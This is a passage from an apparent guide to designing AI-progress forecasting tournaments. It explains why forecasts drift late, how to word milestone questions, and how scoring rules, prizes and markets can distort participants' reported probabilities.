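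**Severity.** Students braced for a serious disease but not for a harmless one. Most forecasters' lives will not change if a model scores 89% rather than 91% on a mathematics benchmark. If bracing occurs in AI tournaments, it is more likely on questions about frightening outcomes, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon, where expecting the worst would mean raising the probability.

People seem to brace for losses more than for missed gains. In versions of the billing experiment that offered a refund instead of a bill, estimates of the chance of a refund stayed around the correct 25%, even among students who badly needed the money. A forecaster who would be pleased to see an AI win a medal only misses a gain if it doesn't, while a translator who fears for her job stands to lose something if a milestone is reached. If the billing result carries over, the translator will brace more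 strongly, so bracing in a mixed crowd could raise forecasts on balance, the opposite of late pessimistic drift.

Concern for reputation seems the most plausible reason for forecasters to become more pessimistic as the result nears. Carroll and colleagues argue that people feel more pressure to defend a prediction when others will soon be able to check it. This pressure often makes them think more carefully, but it can also make them too critical of their own view. Jarrett (2017), in *As news approaches, even optimists brace for the worst*, mentions a related suggestion that people with high self-esteem brace less for bad news because they worry less about looking foolish.

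Which forecasts look foolish depends on the audience. Someone known for bold AI predictions might lower a forecast to avoid another embarrassing miss, while a well-known sceptic might raise theirs for the same reason. A tournament's forecasts would drift down overall only if most participants thought it more embarrassing to believe hype than to miss a breakthrough. That may be true in some circles, and an organiser could ask participants.

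Money or points can give forecasters a stake in the result. A forecaster who has stayed at 80% for months will score well if the milestone is reached, so they have a reason to want it, and bracing would mean lowering the forecast. A forecaster at 20% has the opposite interest and would brace by raising it. These stakes should therefore pull late forecasts towards 50% from both sides, whereas real news tends to push them away from it. Bennett's second experiment is mildly reassuring because participants showed no pessimism when it would have lost them money, but the sums were tiny and the wait was 12 seconds.

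### Reasons forecasts may stay too high

Several other habits make forecasters less likely to turn pessimistic. On a question with a deadline, people may not lower their forecasts enough as time runs out. When 30 days remain, the question is whether AI will do something in those 30 days, but a forecaster may still be asking whether AI can do it soon, and the answer to that changes little between January and December.

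Neglecting the time window can produce far larger errors than any bracing effect measured so far. On the constant-hazard path, the forecast falls from 60% to about 7% with a month left. A forecaster who never adjusted is then 53 points too high, and one who halved the forecast is still 23 points too high. If the second forecaster braces and takes off another five points, the error shrinks to 18 points.

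Some of the students in the bus puzzle made this mistake, though others made the opposite one. Students solving a puzzle are a poor guide to people who forecast every week, but a steep late fall in forecasts may still mean that forecasters are catching up on adjustments they should have made over the previous months. In that case, the fall is larger than the final month alone justifies, but the forecasts can still end at the right probability.

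Reacting slowly to news leaves forecasts too high after a disappointing release and too low after an impressive one. If Ines had waited until June to account for the model that reached 81% in April, she would have stayed at 50% for two months when she thought the evidence supported 70%. Her forecast would have been pessimistic even if she had no fear of disappointment.

Wishful thinking, or judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, is the opposite of bracing. The closest evidence to an AI question comes from *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*, which reports repeated surveys of Californians in the month before a 2010 ballot on legalising cannabis, and again after it. As the vote approached and the polls pointed to defeat, well-informed voters tended to lower their expectations that the measure would pass. But being well informed made less difference among supporters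 than among opponents. Supporters seem to have resisted the bad news, whereas bracing would have made them quicker to accept it.

Some supporters did become more pessimistic, and they were less disappointed by the defeat than those who had stayed hopeful, as the bracing account predicts. They were also less likely to vote, so they may simply have cared less.

Among AI forecasters, wishful thinking would keep enthusiasts' forecasts too high through months without progress, and would keep the forecasts of people who dread a milestone too low after a breakthrough. Bracing would push each group's forecasts the other way. An organiser could help distinguish the two by asking every participant, when the question opens, which outcome they hope for. If the forecasts of those hoping for yes fall further below the expected path in the last weeks than the forecasts of those hoping for no, that points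 towards bracing. If they stay further above it, wishful thinking is the better explanation. If both groups' forecasts fall by the same amount, the cause probably has little to do with their hopes.

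## Writing the question so that a late fall can be interpreted

When forecasts on a milestone drop in December, the forecasters may be lowering their expectations to guard against disappointment. They may also doubt that the paperwork will be finished in time, rather than doubting the technology, or they may have just noticed a rule they missed in January. These explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards, but an organiser can rule out several of them in advance by wording the question carefully.

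### A deadline, a date or a number

Yes-or-no questions with a deadline are easy to understand and settle, but drift is hardest to see in them because most unbiased forecasts on them fall anyway. They also turn near misses into plain failures. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event that had to happen by 7 July and happened on 14 July. Someone who gave it a high probability a year ahead was nearly right, but gets a bad score.

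They prefer to collect a probability for every date, which also helps explain a late fall in probability because the forecast continues past the deadline. If the deadline is in December and the lost probability moves to January and February, forecasters expect a delay, but if it moves to the distant future, they have changed their minds about the technology.

Date forecasts still move later as time passes without the event. With a constant hazard and a 60% chance of success within a year, the median date is always about nine months away. On 1 January it is in early October, and on 1 July, if nothing has happened, it is in early April of the next year. An unbiased forecaster therefore moves the date one day later each day, and only a faster shift needs explaining.

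A question that asks for a date should also let forecasters answer "never". Zhang and colleagues fitted each researcher's answers to a curve in which the probability of the milestone eventually reaches 100%, and they acknowledge that some researchers may not believe it ever will. To allow for such doubts, the Forecasting Research Institute split the question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel into two parts in 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that AGI would be reached before 2100, and then the year they expected it, assuming it would be reached by then. Without the first part, a forecaster who has come to doubt that AGI will ever be reached can only express that doubt by naming a very late year.

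Numeric questions show how far expectations have moved if the organiser asks for more than one number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's middle estimate was 18%, and their 25th percentile was 9%, meaning they saw a 75% chance of at least 9%. If they had given only the 18%, a later survey could show that they had lowered their estimate, but not whether they had become more certain.

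### One threshold or several

That difference matters a lot on threshold questions. Suppose forecasters in September expect an AI index with no upper limit to end the year at about 500 points, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40. By December they still expect 500, but the standard deviation has shrunk to 12 because so little time is left. Their probability that the index will reach 510 has halved, although they have not become more pessimistic about AI.

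| Threshold | September: 500 ± 40 | December: 500 ± 12 | December: 490 ± 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 490 | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| At least 510 | 40% | 20% | 5% |

If a question has only the upper threshold, an organiser who sees the probability fall from 40% to 20% has to guess why. Adding the lower threshold shows the cause, because growing certainty pushes the two probabilities apart, while a real drop in expectations (the last column) lowers both. So at least one threshold should lie below what forecasters expect and at least one above it.

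Near-duplicate questions are useful here because the organiser wants to learn about the forecasters as well as about AI, although the results of such questions are not independent evidence. Some standard advice discourages them. In its instructions for writing sub-questions, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against variations of the same question because they add little information for the time forecasters spend on them. That is sensible if the aim is to learn as much as possible about AI.

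### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

An organiser who wants a whole probability curve can ask for it in two ways. With fixed years, the forecaster gives the probability that the milestone will be reached by each of several dates. With fixed probabilities, the forecaster gives the dates by which the chance reaches, say, 10%, 50% and 90%. Both methods give points on the same curve, so the choice between them should not matter.

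AI researchers forecast earlier dates when a question gives them probabilities and asks for years than when it gives them years and asks for probabilities. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those given probabilities forecast waits about 29% shorter than those given years, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the waits were 57% shorter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, from 2023. The forecast wait for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 17 years among researchers given probabilities and 34 years among those given years.

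When the 2016 survey asked researchers in what year AI would have even odds of composing a top-40 pop song, the median answer was ten years away, but when it asked for the probability within ten years, the median was only 27.5%. If an organiser collected dates in January and probabilities in December and plotted both on one chart, the forecast could appear to drop by more than 20 points solely because the form of the question changed.

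The effect varies by milestone. In a rough comparison of ten narrow milestones from the same survey, asking about fixed years produced a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the two equal weight. All of these surveys asked about years or decades, and the gap may not be the same over a few weeks.

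They do suggest one way forecasts could fall without any change of wording. In January a forecaster may ask herself when the milestone will arrive, settle on November, and convert that into a fairly high probability for the year. In December she would more naturally ask how likely it is in the next three weeks. If she tends to give lower answers to the second kind of question, her forecast will drop too far when she switches. This is speculation, but an organiser could test it by giving each form to a random half of the participants and keeping them on it throughout.

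Small changes in what the question is about can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines could do all *tasks* better than people by 2047, and all *occupations* by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the gap of almost 70 years surprised Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Some of the gap may come from the text around the questions. Only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations version began with questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Anyone who reruns last year's question should therefore copy its wording, its introduction and the order of questions.

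### Which reference values to show

Forecasters who don't follow a benchmark closely need to know the current record, and most organisers will want to show it. Doing so risks anchoring, where forecasts stay too close to the number shown. One participant in a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind suspected that the display of current scores had lowered uninformed participants' forecasts.

The baseline given to forecasters may also be wrong. Before panelists forecast AI's share of work hours, Murphy and colleagues showed them a baseline of 2%, from an early version of another paper. A revised version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, and their report now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts' 18% forecast was nine times the baseline they had seen, but is only about four times the revised one. If panelists in a later survey are shown the new baseline and their forecasts rise, some of the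 rise may reflect the corrected baseline rather than AI's progress.

Examples can shift answers too, especially for small probabilities. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million among people who filled in "1 in X" next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Forecasts on benchmark questions are rarely that small in January, but many are by the last week of December. An input box that accepts nothing below 1% will hide part of a late fall. Switching from percentages to odds near the deadline may produce a fall even if forecasters haven't changed their minds.

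A reasonable compromise is to show the current record with its date, plus the record a year earlier so that forecasters can see the pace, and to update both on a fixed schedule. The organiser should log what the page showed and when. If forecasts jump on the day the display changes, the participants hadn't been following the news, and their earlier forecasts were out of date.

### Four events that one question often mixes

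The question "Will AI do X by 31 December?" can refer to at least four events: a laboratory has a system that can do X, the laboratory announces the system, the public can use it, or a named body certifies that the system did X. These events can be months apart, and some may never happen.

The surveys of AI researchers ask about a still earlier point, when a leading laboratory could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to be able to beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds within about three years. By early 2023 no such system had appeared, most likely because no leading laboratory had seriously tried to build one. The researchers may well have been right about what was feasible, but a tournament that resolved the question by public results would have scored their forecast as wrong.

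At the other extreme, the expert panel's 2026 AGI question requires a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panelists must also agree that the system exists. A panelist could therefore lower her forecast because she thinks a laboratory will not release its best system, or because she thinks too many of her colleagues will refuse to acknowledge it.

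Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. In November, a trader thinks there is an 80% chance that a system able to do X will exist by the end of the year. If it does, she gives 70% to an announcement in time, and if that comes, 60% to certification in time. Her price for a question that requires all three is

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336,

or about 34%. By mid-December she is just as confident about the system, but an announcement in time is down to 40% and certification after it to 30%. Her price is now 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30, or about 10%. It has lost more than two-thirds of its value while her belief about the capability has not moved. Even if new evidence had raised that belief to 90%, the price would still be only 11%.

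Asking about each stage separately solves this problem. In November, the forecaster would give 80% to the system existing, 56% to it existing and being announced, and 34% to all three stages. In December, she would give 80%, 32% and 10%. These forecasts show that she has become more doubtful about the timing. If she expected a disappointing system, the first number should have dropped too.

Certification delays also bring the effective deadline forward. If the certifying body always takes a month, a system has to do X by the end of November for the question to resolve as yes by 31 December. For the constant-hazard question that started the year at 60%, an unbiased forecast on 1 November would be 14% if success counted immediately, but only 7% with the month's delay, and by 1 December it would be almost zero. An organiser who calculates the expected path using 31 December as the deadline will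 then wrongly judge forecasters who account for the delay to be too pessimistic.

A grace period fixes most of this. The organiser can require that the system did X by 31 December but accept evidence published up to the end of March. This delays scores and prizes by three months and leads to some arguments about backdated claims, so the organiser should also require a dated record of the test. A grace period doesn't help if the owner never mentions the system, so "exists" nearly always has to mean that the system exists and somebody eventually shows it.

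### Who settles the question, and from what source

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The score that counted for 2023 was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also included a method that did about 10% better, but that method used training data that the rules excluded. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

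A reader pointed out that nothing in the text of the Metaculus question ruled out using code. Someone who had helped collect the benchmark's human scores replied that the problems assumed no calculator, because the people tested had not been allowed one. With code, a system can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand candidates until one works. The restriction was written down in a comment from early 2022 on a Metaculus question about MATH.

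The 84.3% came too late to affect the June result. But the answer to a question about reaching 80% by the end of August would have depended on that comment. A forecaster who was at 90% and then discovered the comment would have been right to drop to almost 0% in the last days. Her chart would look as if she had lost confidence in AI, even though she had just seen it do better than she expected.

Something similar happened to a trader in July 2025, on a market about ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. He bought shares in a hurry because he thought people were underestimating how fast AI would improve on hard benchmarks. Then he noticed that the price had not reacted to a new result from xAI's Grok 4, and he read the rules. The market was about the benchmark's prize contest, where entrants could not call models over the internet, had about $50 of computing per submission and had to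 publish their work, so neither Grok 4 nor any similar model that beat it could count. He had been thinking of the public leaderboard, which had different rules, but he couldn't find a market on it. He sold because of the contest's rules and remained as optimistic about AI as before, which a price chart doesn't show.

The organiser can easily solve both problems by putting every restriction in the question itself and saying near the top which well-known results would not count. If a clarification is needed later, the organiser should date it, send it to every participant and mark it on the chart.

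When people judge the outcome, they can also interpret the question's wording differently. One milestone in the 2016 survey required beating "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, given a video of the screen. An analyst who graded the survey's forecasts in 2023 first counted this as achieved because an AI had beaten professionals, then changed the verdict when a reader objected that it had not beaten the very best. Naming the judges in advance, as in the olympiad market that depended on Yudkowsky or Christiano, does not settle how they will read such a phrase.

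In 2025, the expert panel's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. To make the question scorable, they asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% *chance* of a rapid scenario. Readers objected, and the institute corrected its wording. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's results, now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

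The two can differ a good deal. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10% = 28%.

If it becomes clear by late 2030 that progress has not been rapid, her probability falls to zero, but her forecast of the share falls only to 10%. Someone who reads the share as a probability would wrongly conclude that she still gives rapid progress a 10% chance. At least one respondent later admitted to having misread the question, and others probably did too, since the organisers themselves had misdescribed it. As a result, nobody can now tell whether the 23% is a probability or a forecast of the share.

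The organisers had a fair reason to use a vote. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a result that can be scored. They could keep the vote and add an unscored question about what each panelist personally believes.

### A bad question, rewritten

Here is an invented question of a kind that is easy to write:

> Will AI master Benchmark X in 2027?

"Master" has no threshold, "AI" might include a system with a human helper, and it isn't clear whether a laboratory's own claim is enough. A better version takes more space:

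> **By 31 December 2027, will an AI system have scored at least 90% on the full private test set of Benchmark X?** The system gets one attempt per problem. It may run code but may not use the internet or receive human help. There is no limit on cost, and the system need not be publicly available. Scores on the public practice set do not count. The test must finish by 31 December 2027, when forecasting also closes. Evidence published by 31 March 2028 counts if it includes a dated record of the test. The benchmark's maintainers run the private test and confirm the score. If they stop doing so, the organiser cancels the question. A named referee decides disputes. All clarifications appear here with their dates, and every participant receives them. The best confirmed score was 62% on 1 January 2027 and 41% a year earlier, and the organiser updates this record on the first day of each month. The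 linked questions are the same question at 80% and at 95%, whether the developer will announce a score of at least 90% by 31 December 2027, and whether the maintainers will have confirmed it by that date.

The sub-question instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* include a good test for a draft like this, which is to assume that forecasters know only what is on the page and cannot ask questions. The instructions also advise against questions whose answer is almost certain, so if the record reaches 79% before the tournament opens, the 80% threshold should go up.

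Suppose the main forecast drops from 40% to 15% during December. If only (b) and (c) had dropped, forecasters would be expecting a late announcement or a slow confirmation. If the forecast for the 80% threshold has risen meanwhile, they have become more confident of a score in the eighties. If the main forecast and the forecasts for both linked thresholds have all fallen further than their expected paths, and the log contains no clarification or disappointing result from that month, the question's wording doesn't explain the fall.

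## Choosing a scoring rule that rewards honest updates

Even when a question is carefully worded, forecasts can be misleading if participants score better by entering something other than what they believe. Brier and logarithmic scores prevent this for a single forecast. But a milestone question may stay open for a year, so the organiser has to combine each participant's changing forecasts into one score, then convert everyone's scores into prizes. A mistake at either step can reward participants for misreporting their beliefs, and one widely used method leads them to lower their forecasts faster than their actual beliefs fall.

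### Three ways to score a changing forecast

The organiser can score only the forecast that stands at one chosen moment, as Astral Codex Ten does with its January snapshot. Metaculus calls this a spot score, and normally takes it when it first shows participants the Community Prediction, its aggregate of their forecasts. Spot scores give forecasters no reason to exaggerate, but they don't reward later updates.

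Another option is to average the daily scores over the days when the question was open. Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of a research project on crowd forecasting, does this. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, the site calculates a Brier score for each day a participant has an active forecast, and a forecast stays active until the participant replaces it. The site averages these daily scores, subtracts the average of the crowd's median scores over the same days, and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days the participant had a forecast. If a question asks whether something will happen "by" or "before" a date, the site generally closes it as soon as the event happens.

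Metaculus adds up a participant's scores over time and divides the total by the time between the question's opening date and its *scheduled* closing date, counting any time left after an early resolution as zero. If a year-long question resolves after six months, participants score half of what the same forecasts would have scored over the full year. New users are surprised to see a small score for a correct forecast, but this method solves a problem that affects GJ Open.

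### How early resolution distorts forecasts

Suppose a laboratory will release a model on 1 July that has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone no other model can reach this year. If the model succeeds, the question resolves as yes that day. If it fails, the question stays open until 31 December, and everyone enters 0% for the second half of the year. What should a participant enter before July?

Call that forecast x. With a Brier score averaged over the open days, a yes costs (1 − x)², because the question was open only while x was standing. A no costs only half of x², because six months of perfect forecasts dilute the error. The expected score is

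½ × (1 − x)² + ½ × ½x²,

and it is lowest, which is best, at x = 2/3. The participant believes 50% but should enter 67%, which improves the expected score from 0.188 to 0.167.

Each day before July counts twice as much if the answer turns out to be yes, so the best report doubles the honest odds, from 1:1 (50%) to 2:1 (67%). The logarithmic score also gives 67%. Summing over the planned length removes the distortion because each day before July then has the same weight whether the answer is yes or no. The penalty is ½(1 − x)² for a yes and ½x² for a no, so the best report is the honest 50%.

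Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that GJ Open's method has this flaw and show how large it can get. In their main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as no after a year. The early days count 26 times as much after a yes, so the forecast with the best expected score is 74%. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later, the best forecast is 88%. (They print 99.86%, but their formula gives 88%.) Comparing each participant with the crowd doesn't help, since nobody controls the crowd's score.

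Sempere and Lawsen's remedy is the planned-length method, which they note Metaculus already uses. The terms are confusing because Metaculus calls this method "score truncation", while they describe it as *not* truncating the participation rate.

### How the distortion produces a late fall

Most AI milestones could be reached on many different days. If a question closes on day s instead of its planned last day T, averaging over open days multiplies the weight of each earlier day by T/s. With a constant hazard λ, the best odds to report on day t are therefore

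∫ (T/s) λ exp(−λ(s − t)) ds ÷ exp(−λ(T − t)),

where the integral runs over all the remaining days on which a yes could come. Without the factor T/s, this formula gives the honest odds. The table applies it to the constant-hazard question that started the year at 60%, assuming that nothing has happened yet.

| Time since opening | Honest forecast | Best report when averaging over open days |
|---|---|---|
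| One month | 57% | 81% |
| Three months | 50% | 66% |
| Six months | 37% | 45% |
| Nine months | 20% | 23% |
| Eleven months | 7% | 8% |

Near the deadline, a question that resolves yes lasts almost as long as one that resolves no, so the distortion fades. Between the first month and the eleventh, the honest forecast falls by about 50 points and the best-scoring report falls by about 73.

At nine months the participant believes 20% but reports 23%, which is still slightly too high. The constant-hazard path from the 66% reported at three months leads to 30% at nine months, and the participant's report is seven points below it because the spring reports were too high. An organiser could easily mistake this gap for late pessimistic drift and think the participant had lost confidence too quickly.

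Whether real participants do this is less certain. Sempere and Lawsen point to a GJ Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, on which the crowd's early forecasts were much higher than they thought reasonable. They don't believe anyone inflated those forecasts deliberately. People may learn from the scores they receive, or those who happen to forecast high early may rise on the leaderboard. But one question is not enough evidence of this, and the crowd may just have overestimated the chance of a resignation.

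Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the flaw during the original tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored, but other participants voted against fixing it. The company's in-house platform for its superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

An organiser who has to use a site like GJ Open can avoid most of the problem by asking about the situation "as of" a date instead of "by" that date, because the site generally keeps "as of" questions open until the date given. For a benchmark record, this change in wording doesn't affect the answer. If the record passes a 90% threshold in July, participants enter 100% and collect good scores for the rest of the year, and the early days keep their planned weight.

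### Participants who never come back

The planned-length method rewards honesty only from people who keep updating. Someone who enters one forecast in January and never returns is also scored on the second half of the year, when the honest forecast in the July example is either irrelevant or zero. The expected penalty for a single unchanging forecast x is ½ × ½(1 − x)² + ½ × x², which is lowest when x is 33%.

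| Scoring method (belief in January: 50%) | Best January report for someone who will update | Best single report for someone who won't |
|---|---|---|
| One moment, in January | 50% | 50% |
| Average over open days | 67% | 50% |
| Sum over planned length | 50% | 33% |

So none of the three methods suits everyone who also wants to be rewarded for updating. One-time forecasters who understand planned-length scoring will make an aggregate too low in January and too high in December, which hides a late fall instead of creating one. Until 2022, Metaculus gave them another reason to forecast low, because it gave a 50% bonus on a participant's final forecast unless the question resolved early. On a deadline question, participants usually got that bonus if the answer was no, but not if it was an early yes.

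Metaculus acknowledges that people who forget to update can score badly because they lack time, not judgement. It has considered a separate ranking based on the forecast in place when 10% of a question's life has passed. This ranking seems a good addition to an AI tournament whose main ranking is based on planned length. The organiser should then mark one-time forecasts in the data so that nobody mistakes them for a participant's current opinion.

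Even perfect weights don't help if participants care more about this year's points than about later ones. On CSET-Foretell, another forecasting site, a participant in the top 1% wrote about a question on antitrust suits against large technology companies. He said that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while the question could only resolve no in about five years, when he probably wouldn't care. Participants who think this way have a reason to forecast higher than they believe early on, and to become honest as the deadline approaches. Publishing all scores on the scheduled closing date, even for questions that resolved early, would remove most of this incentive.

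### Prizes for the top places

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which only the best score wins. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, so she thinks her chance of winning rises to 80%.

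People do act on this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he modelled both the games and the other entrants' submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Forecasters have less incentive to distort their forecasts when a tournament has more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and competes with 30 others on five numeric questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. With roughly ten or more questions, the forecaster gained much less from distorting one forecast. A tournament on AI probably needs more questions than that, because a single strong model can settle several of them at once.

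Luck also matters more than most people expect. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions. The entrants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

Suppose a tournament has 100 events, each with a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster enters 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random for each event averages 26, which is worse, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If hundreds of people forecast this way, at least a few will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

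Aldous assumed that entrants make independent errors and never update. When he gave even the best entrants errors of 10 or 15 points, accurate forecasters won more often than inaccurate ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities of AI milestones to within a few points, so the extreme version of the paradox probably doesn't apply. An organiser still shouldn't treat one tournament's winner as its best forecaster, or that person's December forecasts as the standard for judging everyone else's.

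### Why those behind gamble late

Before the last few questions of a contest, participants know roughly where they stand. MacKay explains that those in second or third place then have a reason to submit bolder forecasts than they believe are right. When he led a football prediction contest, he switched to more cautious probabilities for the last games to protect his lead. These probabilities nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been submitting all along.

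On an AI question, late gambling often pushes forecasts up. Suppose Ines is 0.2 Brier points behind the leader with one question left, and both believe the milestone has a 10% chance. If she enters 0% and the answer is no, she gains only 0.01 on the leader. If she enters anything above 22% and the answer is yes, she gains enough to win. Her best chance of winning is therefore to enter a forecast above 22%, even though she thinks the milestone is unlikely. Entering less than 10% would make sense only if she trailed by less than 0.01.

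Most deadline questions still open in their last weeks have low probabilities, so gamblers in those contests should usually raise their forecasts, which hides late pessimistic drift rather than causing it. On a milestone that looks almost certain, gamblers who are far behind would lower their forecasts instead. The organiser can reduce both effects by hiding the standings until the end, although participants can still estimate their position from questions that have already resolved.

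Metaculus uses a softer prize rule, dividing the money in proportion to the square of each participant's total Peer score. Peer scores measure how much better or worse a participant did than the others. In a Metaculus contest for AI forecasting systems, 2,055 points earned $7,685 and 1,144 points earned $2,380, so 1.8 times the points brought 3.2 times the money.

Squaring still favours some risk. A gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 20 points raises the expected prize by about 4% for someone with 100 points, but by only 0.04% for someone with 1,000. The tiny effect at 1,000 points supports Metaculus' view that the rule is essentially proper when there are many independent questions. But people whose sum is negative get no prize and can't lose money, so they have a strong incentive to gamble near the end.

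### Lotteries that keep forecasts honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize and no random element can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has only finitely many possible winners, but a participant can choose among infinitely many forecasts, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as well as the honest one.

They propose a lottery instead. With n participants and scores R between 0 and 1, where higher is better, participant i wins with probability

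1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average score of the others).

In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Honesty is the better strategy because her chance of winning rises linearly with her own score. The formula only works with a score that has a worst possible value, so it can use a Brier score but not a logarithmic one.

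The drawback is that skill hardly matters. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 300 people, even a perfect forecaster facing the worst possible opponents would have a 1 in 150 chance. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It almost always finds the best forecaster if there are enough questions, but it guarantees honesty only if news about one question gives participants no information about the others, which is clearly not the case for AI benchmarks.

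Paying everyone in proportion to their score would also keep forecasters honest, but the organiser couldn't fix the total prize money in advance. For a small AI tournament with a fixed budget, the first lottery is probably the safest choice, as long as participants accept that the best forecaster usually doesn't win.

Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. After a first round with very few forecasts, the *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament required at least three comments from each participant. One of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they now comment less, especially when there is prize money. If someone finds a disqualifying clause in the rules and doesn't mention it, the other forecasts may not fall until much later. Scoring a group on its joint forecast would give its members a reason to share what they know, at least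 with each other.

Some participants copy the existing crowd forecast instead of looking for information. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Astral Codex Ten, points out that this is the best way to collect points on a large number of questions. Copying leaves the crowd's number unchanged on the day, which the column presents as reassuring, but people who copy to save effort rarely update later, so their forecasts on a deadline question stay too high as time runs out. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions to make copying harder.

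### What market prices add

Traders don't lose points for keeping their positions when they should update, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit from it. But traders have to pay now and wait for the outcome. *Forecasting rules and their flaws* lists this as the weakness of judging forecasters by profit, because it discourages them from working on long-term questions. If the platform lends traders money to make up for the wait, their profits depend heavily on the terms of the loan.

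Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and believes that a milestone has a 2% chance of being reached. A "no" share pays one dollar in a year if the milestone isn't reached. Its expected value is 98 cents, so the trader will pay at most 0.98/1.04, or about 94.2 cents, and won't bet against a "yes" price below 5.8 cents. With one month left, that limit drops to 2.3 cents. The "yes" price could therefore fall from 5.8 cents to 2.3 cents without anyone changing their mind about the milestone.

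By the same calculation, the price of a milestone with a 98% chance can rise from about 94 cents to almost 98. Near 50%, waiting shifts the price by at most two cents in either direction. This friction can therefore explain a small late fall in the price of an unlikely milestone, but not a drop from 40% to 15%. If the platform pays interest on money held in positions, waiting may have no effect on the price.

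Fees have a different effect because they don't shrink as the deadline nears. If the right price has fallen to half a cent but the market still shows 1.5 cents, a fee of one cent per share takes the whole expected profit. Nobody corrects the price, so it stays too high until the question resolves.

When few people trade in a market, one order can move the price a long way. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 case on the prediction market PredictIt, when an unknown pollster published a probably fake poll about a US Senate race. The price of the sitting senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to a low of 63 and closed the day at 70. A trader who sells in December to raise cash can cause a similar dip without any news. An organiser who studies a late fall in a market should therefore record the best current offers to buy and sell and the number of shares traded, not just the last price.

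Traders using play money don't give up interest they could have earned elsewhere, but they still can't use the balance committed to one question on others. Play money also brings back the leaderboard problem, since traders who want the highest balance have a reason to gamble. Witkowski and colleagues suggest a lottery here too, with each trader's chance of winning the prize proportional to their balance.

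### Reputation and seeing other people's forecasts

Some experts care more about their reputation than about points or money. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models how this affects updates. In the model, two experts each make a yes-or-no forecast, receive new evidence and forecast again. Employers then judge each expert's ability from the full record and the outcome. Able experts get more reliable evidence, so their two pieces of evidence agree more often. An expert who keeps her first forecast can therefore look more able than one who changes it.

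Suppose her new evidence contradicts her first forecast, but the platform has told her that a colleague agrees with that forecast. The agreement makes her more confident that the forecast will turn out right, so if she is a less able expert, she may repeat it and leave out the new evidence.

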